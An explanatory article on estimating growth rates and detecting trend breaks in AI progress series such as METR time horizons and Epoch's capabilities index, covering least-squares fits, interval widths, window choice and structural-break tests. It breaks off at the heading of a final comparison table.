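# Detecting trend breaks in AI progress with rolling-window growth estimates

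## How a rolling-window fit measures growth

Many measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as the computing power used for the largest models and the length of the tasks those models can complete, have grown for years by a roughly constant percentage. A rolling-window fit estimates that percentage from recent data. The analyst fits an exponential curve to the latest stretch of a series, records the growth rate, and repeats the fit as new points arrive and old ones drop out. A lasting change in the rate is a trend break. Detecting a break early helps with planning, because a schedule that assumes a doubling every seven months will soon be wrong if doublings start to come every four. But most AI series have few, noisy data points, so the estimated rate changes from one fit to the next even when the underlying rate has not.

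### Slope, yearly factor and doubling time

If a quantity y starts at y₀ and grows exponentially, its value after t years is

y(t) = y₀ · e^(g·t)

and the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln y(t) = ln y₀ + g · t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. On a log scale a rise from 1 to 2 covers the same height as a rise from 100 to 200, so repeated multiplication by the same factor looks like a steady climb.

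The slope g is the growth rate per year. The yearly growth factor is e^g, and the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g.

| Growth rate per year | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2 | 365 days |
| 1.39 | 4 | 183 days |
| 2.08 | 8 | 122 days |
| 2.77 | 16 | 91 days |

Doubling times are easy to picture, but growth rates are better for comparing pace. Cutting the doubling time from 365 to 183 days adds 0.69 per year to the growth rate, and so does cutting it from 183 to 122 days, even though the first cut is three times as large in days.

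### What the series measure

METR, a research group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, largely in software, and timed people on most of them. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length and took the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can work alone for two hours.

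The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The frontier's ECI score already rises in a roughly straight line, so there is no need to take logarithms. The slope is given in points a year, because a percentage would be meaningless on an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

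A slope on such a scale can still be converted into a doubling time if the scale can be linked to a measure such as METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the index. On the paper's unscaled version of the index, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and across models the logarithm of METR's horizon rose by 3.69 per unit. Multiplying these gives a growth rate of 2.03 per year for the horizon, which is a yearly factor of 7.6 and a doubling time of 4.1 months. The main text gives around five months for this slope, and a footnote gives about four. The footnote is correct, as a doubling time of five months would mean a yearly factor of only 5.3.

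Adoption series measure the number of users, or the share of people or firms that use AI. A share cannot exceed 100%, so its exponential growth has to end. Revenue series track what AI companies earn, often as an annualised figure such as the latest month's sales times twelve.

Price series track the price of a fixed level of performance. Their growth rate is negative, so the doubling time becomes a halving time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports, citing the annual survey *AI Index 2025*, that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Over two years, that is a continuous rate of decline of ln 280 ÷ 2, or 2.8 per year, which halves the price about every three months. This calculation uses only the two endpoints, so it can't show whether the pace changed in between.

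### The procedure

The analyst first decides whether to fit every model or only frontier records, the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Records follow the best available capability and exclude small, cheap models, but they leave far fewer points to fit. In a table of well over a hundred models, Epoch AI lists thirteen records among reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) from September 2024 to June 2026. Using records also introduces a bias, because a model whose score came out too high by luck enters the series and keeps out later models that may be just as good.

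Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to address this problem by running its fits on records, on the mainline numbered releases of three developers, and on two daily series made from the records. One daily series carries the best score forward until a new record replaces it, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line series guards against an artifact in which more frequent releases look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

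*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a simple method: convert dates to days since the start of the series, take logarithms of the values, fit a straight line, and convert its slope into a doubling time. Converting the two ends of the slope's interval in the same way gives the interval for the doubling time. Applied to 47 values of the training compute of frontier models, dated September 2010 to August 2024, this method gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months.

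Using the logarithm is a modeling choice that the data should support. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line on the original scale or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for models that answer without written-out reasoning, found a narrower lead over the hyperbola. The exponential accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 82% for the hyperbola and 46% for the straight line. This rules out the straight line. The exponential was preferred to the hyperbola partly because the hyperbola's date of infinity varied widely across refits to resampled data.

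Then the analyst chooses a window, which can be a stretch of time, such as the last twelve months, or a number of the most recent data points. A longer window averages out more noise but is more likely to mix the old pace with the new. This choice can matter more than any other step. In exploratory work on ten models from 2023 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months. When they used only the 2024 models, it was about three months, and they concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

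Within the window, least squares picks the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With z for the logarithm of y, and bars for averages over the window, its slope is

g = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(zᵢ − z̄) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

A point affects the slope more the further it is from the average date, so the oldest and newest points matter most and those in the middle have almost no effect. The residual scatter is the typical distance of the points from the line. The width of the interval around g depends on this scatter and on the number and spacing of the points. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

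Finally, the window moves forward and the fit is repeated. (An expanding window keeps its start and only adds new points.) Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so three rising estimates in a row are much weaker evidence than three estimates from separate data would be. Old values can also change between fits. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores jointly, so a new benchmark result can shift the score of a model released years ago.

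### Breaks, jumps, curves and noise

A growth rate can differ from the previous one for at least four reasons. Each invented series in the table has eight readings, one per period. The last column gives the slope in each successive window of four readings, in doublings per period.

| | Readings | Slope in each window |
|---|---|---|
| Trend break | 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128, 512, 2048 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 |
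| Level jump | 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.3, 1.0 |
| Gradual curvature | 1, 2, 4.5, 11, 32, 102, 362, 1448 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Noise | 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 32, 64, 128 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 |

The trend-break series doubles every period up to the fourth reading and quadruples every period after that. Its slope ratio, the slope after the break date divided by the slope before it, is 2. The level-jump series has one extra doubling and then continues at its old growth rate. In the gradual-curvature series, the growth rate rises slightly each period, and there is no break date. The noise series doubles every period, but its fifth reading was measured at twice the true value.

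The break, the jump and the misreading produce identical data through the fifth reading, when the slope is 1.3 in all three cases, so no statistical method can distinguish them at that point from the data alone. If an analyst declares a break whenever the slope passes 1.25, the rule detects the real break one period after it happens but also produces two false alarms, which are declared breaks where the growth rate did not change. A threshold of 1.6 avoids both false alarms but increases the detection delay, the time from the break to its declaration, from one period to two. The misreading also distorts a later estimate. When it is the oldest of the four points in the window, it lowers the slope to 0.7, and a steady series appears to slow.

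Real series can combine these patterns. Epoch AI therefore compared a single line with a pair of separate lines, which allow both a jump and a change of slope, and with several smooth curves that accelerate without a break. Growth can also slow smoothly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of several S-shaped curves, one for each component of capability. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally hardly at all. A rolling window over the middle phase would show the growth rate falling without a break at any particular date.

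METR's estimates can be very noisy. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or fifteen months of progress at a doubling time of four months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concludes that the trend is clear over several years but disappears in the noise over shorter windows.

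### Four models from METR's table

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the models' horizons with a larger set of tasks. Four models from its table, chosen here only for illustration, each set a record when they came out.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Day | Horizon (minutes) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 0 | 60 | 4.09 |
| o3 | 16 April | 51 | 121 | 4.80 |
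| GPT-5 | 7 August | 164 | 214 | 5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 273 | 320 | 5.77 |

The average day is 122 and the average logarithm is 5.01. The slope formula has a numerator of 256.4 and a denominator of 44,490, so the line rises by 0.00576 per day, or 2.10 per year. That is a yearly growth factor of 8.2. The corresponding doubling time is about 120 days, with a 95% interval of roughly 66 to 690 days, based on four points over nine months.

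Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the remaining three points give a doubling time of about 158 days and a yearly factor of 5.0. Growth looks slower without it because the horizon doubled in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The doubling time was then 137 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. A rolling window of three points would start at 95 days and move to 158. On a chart this would look like a sharp slowdown, a 40% fall in the growth rate, but there are only two windows and they share two of their three points. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's doubling time for models since 2024, based on a fuller set, was 89 days.

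Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May with a horizon of 101 minutes, is not among the four models because o3 had already reached 121 minutes. An analyst who keeps all models would include it, but the doubling time would change only slightly, to 118 days. Although it lies well below the line, its release date is close to the average, so it has little effect on the slope.

The table also predates METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on extreme values of the fitted parameters. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the other three unchanged, the correction alone would lengthen the doubling time in the example from 120 to about 138 days.

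## How accurate the estimated growth rate is

The interval in the four-model example includes doubling times of both two months and two years, so the 120-day estimate alone is nearly useless for detecting a change of pace. The textbook formula that gives the interval's width can also be used to calculate how long a window must be to distinguish one pace from another, if the formula's assumptions hold.

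### The standard error of the slope

Imagine that the same underlying trend produced a fresh set of models, with fresh noise, many times over. The fitted slope would differ each time, and the standard error is the typical size of its miss. For a least-squares line it is

SE(g) = s ÷ √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the residual scatter. To get s, add up the squared residuals, divide by the number of points minus two, and take the square root. The subtraction allows for the line's height and slope, which the fit has already adjusted to the same data. The number of points minus two is called the degrees of freedom.

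In a long series, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the slope. In a short series, the estimate of the scatter is itself rough, so the interval has to extend further. It extends 2.45 standard errors with six degrees of freedom and 4.30 with two.

In the four-model example, the residuals are −0.21, 0.20, 0.12 and −0.11. Their squares add up to 0.109, which gives a residual scatter of 0.233. The squared distances of the dates from their mean add up to 44,490, whose square root is 211 days. Dividing 0.233 by 211 gives a standard error of 0.0011 per day, or 0.40 per year. Multiplying this by 4.30 gives a margin of 1.74 either side of the estimated growth rate of 2.10, so the interval runs from 0.37 to 3.84 per year. This corresponds to doubling times from about 690 down to 66 days. The interval is lopsided in days because doubling time is inversely proportional to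 the growth rate. Using the long-series multiplier of 1.96 would give 87 to 193 days, which is too narrow for a series of four models.

Window length affects the error more strongly than one might expect. If developers release r models a year at a steady pace, a window of W years holds about rW of them, and their average squared distance from the middle of the window is W²/12. The sum under the root is then about rW³/12, and

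SE(g) ≈ s · √(12 ÷ (r · W³))

The error in the estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to the window length raised to the power 3/2, because a longer window contains more points and spreads them over more time. Halving the window multiplies the error by 2.8. Doubling the number of models within the same window reduces the error by only 29%.

The table below assumes one model every 52 days, a true doubling time of four months and a residual scatter of 0.35. That scatter is realistic for time horizons, since METR's intervals for the four models in the example imply individual errors of about 0.25 to 0.37 on the log scale. Each row shows the interval an analyst would report if the estimate were exactly right.

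| Models | Months from first to last | Standard error, per year | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.10 | 1.2 months to no upper limit |
| 8 | 12 | 0.38 | 2.8 to 7.2 months |
| 12 | 19 | 0.20 | 3.3 to 5.1 months |
| 16 | 26 | 0.13 | 3.5 to 4.6 months |

With four models, the interval includes zero growth. With eight models over a year on a four-month trend, it still includes a doubling time of seven months, the long-run figure that Kwa and colleagues found, even if the point estimate is exactly right and the noise is well behaved. Twelve models over nineteen months would be enough to rule out the seven-month trend.

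### When the window straddles a change

These intervals assume that the growth rate is constant throughout the window. For some time after a trend break, the window includes data from both before and after the break, so the fitted slope lies between the old growth rate and the new one.

Suppose the points lie evenly across the window and a fraction f of the window comes after the break. Measure time t in window lengths, so that the window runs from 0 to 1 and the break falls at 1 − f. Compared with a series that had kept its old rate, the logarithm gains some extra height, which is zero up to the break and then climbs with slope Δ, the change in the growth rate. Because the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the readings, it moves by exactly the slope of a line fitted to this extra height alone:

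12Δ · ∫ (t − ½)(t − 1 + f) dt, from t = 1 − f to t = 1, = f²(3 − 2f) · Δ

The factor of 12 appears because the average squared distance of evenly spread dates from their middle is 1/12 of the window's length squared. The fitted slope has moved by 16% of the true change when a quarter of the window lies after the break, by 50% when half does, and by 84% when three-quarters does. It moves slowly at first because the new trend has not yet risen far above the old one.

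A level jump behaves quite differently. Its extra height is zero before the jump and J afterwards, and the same calculation gives a false slope of

6J · f(1 − f) ÷ W

The jump's effect on the estimated growth rate rises steeply as soon as the window reaches the jump, peaks at 1.5J/W when the jump is in the middle of the window, and falls to zero once the whole window is after the jump.

The next table shows the results of applying both formulas to a one-year window on a series that had been doubling every seven months. In the middle column, the doubling time permanently shortens to four months. In the right-hand column, the series doubles in a single jump (J = 0.69) and then continues at its old pace.

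| Months since the event | Fitted doubling time after a trend break | Fitted doubling time after a one-off doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 | 6.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 | 5.1 months | 3.7 months |
| 9 | 4.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |

After three months, the estimate for the jump looks like a complete acceleration, while the estimate for the real acceleration has barely changed. After nine months, the two estimates are almost the same, and they separate only as the event leaves the window.

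Noise makes this worse. In the eight-model example, the interval extended 0.93 per year either side of the slope. The trend break moves the slope by 0.14 after three months, 0.45 after six and 0.89 after twelve, so even a window entirely on the new trend would typically give an interval that still contains the old rate. The jump moves the slope by 1.04 after six months, enough for a typical interval to exclude the true growth rate even though that rate never changed. A narrow interval can also exclude the true rate, because it reflects the noise around the line and is calculated on the assumption that a straight line is the right model.

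Both formulas are exact only for many evenly spread points. With n points, the peak effect of a jump is n/(n + 1) times the formula's value, or 1.33J/W for eight models. Uneven release dates matter more. The fitted slope generally moves sooner than the formula implies if many models come out soon after a break, and later if few do.

### Why printed intervals are too narrow

The standard-error formula also assumes that the residuals are independent and have equal variance. AI series violate these assumptions in ways that mostly make the 95% interval too narrow, so it contains the true growth rate less than 95% of the time.

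Residuals in a time series tend to resemble their neighbours. Successive models may share a base model or a training method, and the true pace may drift a little above and below its average. Suppose adjacent residuals have a correlation of 0.5, halving with each further step. For eight evenly spaced points, the slope's true standard error is then 1.3 times what it would be with independent residuals. The computed scatter is also about 20% too small, because a line can follow a slow drift more closely than independent noise. Together, these effects make the true standard error about 1.6 times the computed one, so the 95% interval contains the true slope only about 80% of the time.

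The problem is extreme in a daily series that carries the best score forward, because nearly all of its 365 values a year are copies of the previous day's value. Treating them as independent would make the standard error almost seven times smaller than with eight models, although the extra values contain no information.

Epidemiologists had this problem during the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak, when some of them fitted growth curves to cumulative case counts. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* explains that standard least squares is inappropriate for such data because it assumes independent observations, and each cumulative count includes all the earlier ones. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 published estimates of the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects in a population without immunity.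 The median uncertainty interval was about 85% narrower in the 11 models that used cumulative counts than in the five that used separate counts, such as weekly ones. The comparison covers few models, and they differed in other ways too. But King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) also warned, in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, that common fitting practices can produce large errors together with far too much confidence in the results.

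Growth estimates based on counts, such as numbers of users, can also understate the uncertainty. A common model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events happen independently, so the variance equals the mean. For a million users, it implies random variation of only 0.1%, far less than a marketing campaign or a school holiday might cause. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* compared this model with one that estimates the variability from the data, using sliding windows on outbreaks of influenza, COVID-19 and Ebola. The two models give the same point estimates by construction, but the Poisson intervals were much narrower. For influenza and COVID-19, they were too narrow to distinguish from the estimate on the chart.

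A model is more likely to set a record when its score is too high by luck, so the errors in frontier records are mostly upward and vary less than the errors of all models. The residual scatter therefore tends to come out too small, which makes the interval too narrow. The slope can also be wrong if the number of models competing for the record changes, because the upward error grows with that number. With a scatter of 0.35, the best score among four equally capable models will be 0.36 too high on average, and the best among eight will be 0.50 too high. If developers moved from four such releases a year to eight, the record would rise by an extra 0.14, or 15%, without any improvement in the models.

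Errors that all the points share are harder to notice because they don't show up in the residuals. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that an unusually easy sample of tasks lengthens every model's estimated horizon, so the models' errors are highly correlated. An error that raises every logarithm by the same amount shifts the trend line up without changing its slope, so they were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

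Errors in estimated task length bias the growth rate if they vary with task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with human estimates of difficulty. The time horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with every 104 days on the team's own tasks, which makes the growth rate almost 50% higher. The annotators had probably underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which shortened the weaker models' estimated horizons and made growth look faster. Resampling within SWE-bench Verified would not have revealed the discrepancy.

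In a second example, METR added 73 tasks to its task set, removed 15 and updated 53 in January 2026. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), which is a 26% higher growth rate for the same period and mostly the same models. The new figure lies within the old interval, but that interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks. As METR noted, the two sets overlapped substantially, so one would have expected a smaller change. Long tasks remain a weak point because only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. If the estimates for the other 26 tend to err in the same direction, they would shift the horizons of the strongest models together.

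Many published intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data with replacement, refits the trend to each, and takes the range that holds 95% of the results. The interval reflects only the variation in whatever the analyst resamples. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, each time resampling task families, then tasks within them, then runs on each task. Their interval of 171 to 249 days around a doubling time of 212 days allows for different tasks and runs. Every sample used the same AI models, so the interval doesn't reflect how the estimate might differ if developers had released somewhat stronger or weaker models, or released them at other times.

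Resampling the models instead helps little when there are few of them. Four models give 256 equally likely samples, and about a third of these contain no more than two different models. Resampling the residuals of a fit to n models makes the spread of the refitted slopes too small by a factor of √((n − 2)/n). The interval is usually taken from the percentiles of those slopes, which omits the larger multiplier on the standard error that short series need. Even with independent, normally distributed errors, a 95% interval built this way would cover the true slope about 86% of the time with eight models and 70% with four.

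### Coverage in simulated epidemics

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the researcher sets the true value. Early epidemic data closely resemble AI progress data statistically, since both are short, noisy series that grow roughly exponentially. In *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number*, O’Driscoll, Harry and colleagues (2020) simulated epidemics with a constant basic reproduction number. They applied seven common methods to the first 6, 9, 12 and 15 weeks of each epidemic. One method fitted a straight line to the logarithm of weekly cases, which is the same kind of fit that analysts use for AI trends.

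Coverage fell as the window grew, for every method and noise level. With no noise added to the simulated counts, the straight-line method's intervals contained the true value in only 25% of epidemics at 15 weeks. With heavy noise, its coverage was 98% at 6 weeks and 90% at 15 weeks. Two other growth-rate methods, based on the Poisson distribution and on maximum likelihood, reached only 45% at 15 weeks under the same noise.

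More data and less noise made the intervals less reliable, even though the estimates became more accurate. With no added noise, the methods' average errors fell from between 0.68 and 1.29 at six weeks to between 0.32 and 0.48 at fifteen. But the intervals also narrowed, around a value that was still biased. Heavy noise kept the straight-line method's coverage high because it made the intervals almost five times as wide as they were without noise.

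The bias also made transmission seem to be slowing when it was constant, because most methods overestimated the reproduction number at first and their estimates then fell toward the true value. O'Driscoll and colleagues suspected the same effect in an early analysis of COVID-19 in China, where the estimated reproduction number fell from 7.93 on 29 December 2019 to 2.60 on 18 January 2020. The analysis attributed this fall to control measures, but most of it came before 2 January, when no significant measures were in place.

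The exact percentages do not carry over to AI, because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and converting a growth rate into a reproduction number adds its own errors. But the mechanism does apply, especially to adoption series approaching saturation. When a straight line is the wrong shape for the data, more points narrow the interval without removing the bias.

### How long the window should be

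*Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) illustrates the trade-off between short and long windows with one simulated epidemic whose true initial growth rate was 0.547 per week. Each fit started in week 1 and ended between week 3 and week 13. Among the longer windows, the estimate fell with each added week because growth was already slowing. Ma concluded that there is no reliable method for choosing the window.

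Changing the fitting window can shift the estimate by far more than the width of the reported interval. *The R0 package*, a paper on software for estimating reproduction numbers, used data from the 1918 influenza pandemic in Germany. An exponential fit to the first 32 days gave a reproduction number of 1.34, with an interval of 1.33 to 1.36. A fit to days 7 to 22 gave 1.56.

Even when the analyst knows that a break has happened, keeping some of the data from before it often gives a more accurate estimate of the new growth rate. In the earlier example, with one model every 52 days and a scatter of 0.35, suppose the doubling time changed from seven months to four just before the latest four models. A fit to those four has no bias, but its standard error is 1.10 per year. A fit to the latest eight has a standard error of only 0.38, but it underestimates the new growth rate by 0.45, half the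 change, because the break is at the midpoint. Combining bias and noise (as the root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of 0.58, about half that of the unbiased fit.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved a general version of this for forecasting. Old data are most worth keeping when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the series has become noisier. In the simplest case, where the forecast is an average and the noise has not changed, the best share of pre-break data is

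1 ÷ (2 · m · d²)

where m is the number of observations since the break and d is the size of the break divided by the noise. With eight new observations and a break half as large as the noise, a quarter of the data should come from before the break. If the break is as large as the noise, the share drops to 6%, which is less than one observation.

In practice the analyst knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break and compared ways of choosing the window. The table shows results for series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by that of a fit to all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. The estimated break dates came from a test that searches the series for breaks.

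| Change | Data after the true date only | Data after the estimated date only | Average of forecasts from many windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Noise quadruples, coefficients unchanged | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

For the large break, cutting the data at the estimated date was almost as good as knowing the true date. For the small break, averaging over windows of many lengths without estimating a date worked better, because small breaks are hard to locate. When the small break came after observation 25, the estimated date averaged observation 16. Cutting the data reduced accuracy when only the noise had changed. These results favour averaging over several windows for AI series, which have small samples and moderate changes of pace. However, even the shortest simulated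 series was much longer than most AI series.

This advice is for forecasting, and it conflicts with early detection. The older half of the window made the eight-model fit more accurate, but it also hid half of the change. Estimating the current rate as accurately as possible and detecting whether it has changed may require different windows.

The growth rate may also change gradually, with no break date to find. If it rises by a per year each year, a fit over W years recovers the rate at the middle of the window and so underestimates the current rate by aW/2. Adding the square of this bias to the square of the standard error and minimising the total gives

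W⁵ = 72 · s² ÷ (r · a²)

If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four over two years, a is 0.45. With eight models a year and a scatter of 0.35, the best window is then about 17 months. This length is not very sensitive to the inputs, because they determine its fifth power. Developers would have to release 32 times as many models to halve the best window.

*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) analyses a broad class of forecasting models whose parameters change gradually. If the window holds the latest R of T observations, the squared error from noise is proportional to 1/R and the squared error from outdated data is proportional to R²/T². Their sum is smallest when R is proportional to T^(2/3), so a series eight times as long calls for a window four times as long. The constant of proportionality is unknown,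 so the paper's method estimates the current parameters with a separate regression that allows for drift, then picks the window whose forecast is closest to the one those parameters imply.

In simulations, the method forecast very well when change was gradual and was competitive when change was abrupt. On real data the gains were modest. For quarterly growth in US output, it reduced forecast errors by 1.3% to 7.7% when it beat a fixed window of 40 quarters. For inflation, whose parameters were more stable, it hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons. It also did worse during the recession of 2007 to 2009, which Inoue and colleagues attributed to an outlier. Few AI series are long enough for the method. In the simulations and forecasts by Inoue and colleagues, the shortest window it could choose after detecting a change was 20 observations, and METR re-estimated only 14 models with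 its larger task set.

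## How statistical tests decide that a trend has broken

Noise alone can give two windows different slopes, so to test for a trend break, an analyst calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data.

### Comparing two windows

A common shortcut is to check whether the two 95% intervals overlap. This is a poor test, because the standard error of the difference between two slopes from separate windows is

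√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which is smaller than the sum of the two errors. If both windows have the same standard error, a difference of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least that large only 5% of the time. But the intervals separate only when the difference reaches 3.92 standard errors. Waiting for them to separate therefore gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% and misses many real changes. Some analysts instead check whether the new estimate lies outside the old interval. That ignores the error in the new estimate and raises the false-alarm rate to 17%.

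If two adjacent one-year windows each contain eight models, with the residual scatter of 0.35 from the earlier examples, each slope has a standard error of 0.38 per year and the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 0.54. Allowing for the small sample, the slopes must differ by 1.17 per year to be significant. If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, the slope rises by only 0.89 per year, and the test would detect this change about one time in three. The slopes' confidence intervals would stop overlapping only at a difference of about 1.86 per year, roughly twice the actual change.

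### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the residuals. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, in *strucchange*, a paper on software for such tests, give the statistic as

F = ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ k) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 2k))

where S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, n is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A straight line has a height and a slope, so k is 2. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and F compares the improvement per extra coefficient with the scatter that remains.

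If there is no break and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, F follows a known distribution. For 17 models, it exceeds 3.81 only 5% of the time. F reaches that value when fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared residuals by 37%.

A high F is evidence against a single line, but it doesn't show that the growth rate changed. The two lines can differ in height as well as slope, so a jump in level can also produce a high F. Gradual curvature can too. To test the growth rate alone, an analyst can force the two lines to meet at the break date.

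The test also requires a date chosen without looking at the data. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown in many countries. They single out 1974 because they have seen output slow afterward, so an ordinary test at that date is invalid. The test is also invalid when an analyst notices a bend in a chart of AI progress, finds a model released at about that time, and tests for a break at its release.

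### Searching for the date

The solution is to calculate F at every possible date and take the largest value, known as sup-F. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but analysts rarely used it for the next three decades because nobody knew how large the maximum would be by chance.

A 17-model series with at least three models on each side of the break has 12 possible dates. If the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 46%. In fact they are highly correlated, since moving the date by one model changes the two groups only slightly. Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the maximum for large samples in 1993, and Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, published more accurate critical values. For two coefficients, the 5% value of F is 2.99 at a single date in the middle of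 the sample, but 5.86 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample and 6.40 when it covers the middle 90%. (Andrews's table gives twice these values because it uses a form of the statistic that is not divided by k.)

Tests based on large-sample theory often overstate the evidence for a break in short series. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested for a break in a seven-coefficient model of US output, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no break. Hansen then generated artificial series without a break, ran the whole search on each, and counted how often the maximum test statistic was at least as large as in the real data. This bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.106, so the break was no longer significant, even with about 200 observations.

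Andrews's theory also assumes that the explanatory variables have stable statistical properties over time, but the explanatory variable in a trend fit is the date, which only increases. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the critical values also perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise varies in size. They recommend a bootstrap as well. The table is therefore only a rough guide for AI series.

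Even when a break is real, its date can be uncertain. If an average shifts by d times the noise, a standard 95% interval extends 11/d² observations either side of the estimated date. That is 11 observations if the shift is as large as the noise and about three if it is twice the noise. Using this method at the 90% level, Hansen found an interval of 1979 to 1982 for the possible break in US output. A second method, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval of 1981 to 2011, which reaches the end of the data and excludes the estimated date of late 1980.

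The search also has little power to detect a break near the end of the sample, where a break would matter most for current estimates. Hansen describes an alternative that compares the residuals of the latest few points with those of every earlier stretch of the same length. With 13 earlier models and four new ones, there are only ten earlier stretches. Even without a break, the latest stretch would be more extreme than all ten about one time in eleven.

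### Several breaks and the BIC

A series may break more than once. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, a search for one break can miss both changes, because no single date splits the series into two straight stretches. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) developed tests for several breaks at unknown dates, including a test of a given number of breaks against one more. Their algorithm finds the best set of dates without fitting every combination separately. Another approach, which Hansen describes, is to find one break, split the series there, and test each part again.

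In short series, the number of possible break placements quickly becomes a problem. With 17 models and at least three in each segment, there are 12 ways to place one break, 45 ways to place two and 56 ways to place three. Fitting two breaks means estimating three heights, three slopes and two dates, or eight parameters, from 17 points.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers a way to choose between models of different complexity. For normally distributed errors, up to a constant,

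BIC = n · ln(S ÷ n) + p · ln n

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of parameters. The lowest value wins. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter, or 2.83 for 17 models. One break adds a height, a slope and a date, so it must lower the first term by at least 8.5.

The table shows how strong the evidence for one break has to be under each rule.

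| Rule, for 17 models | F required | Squared residuals the two lines must remove |
|---|---|---|
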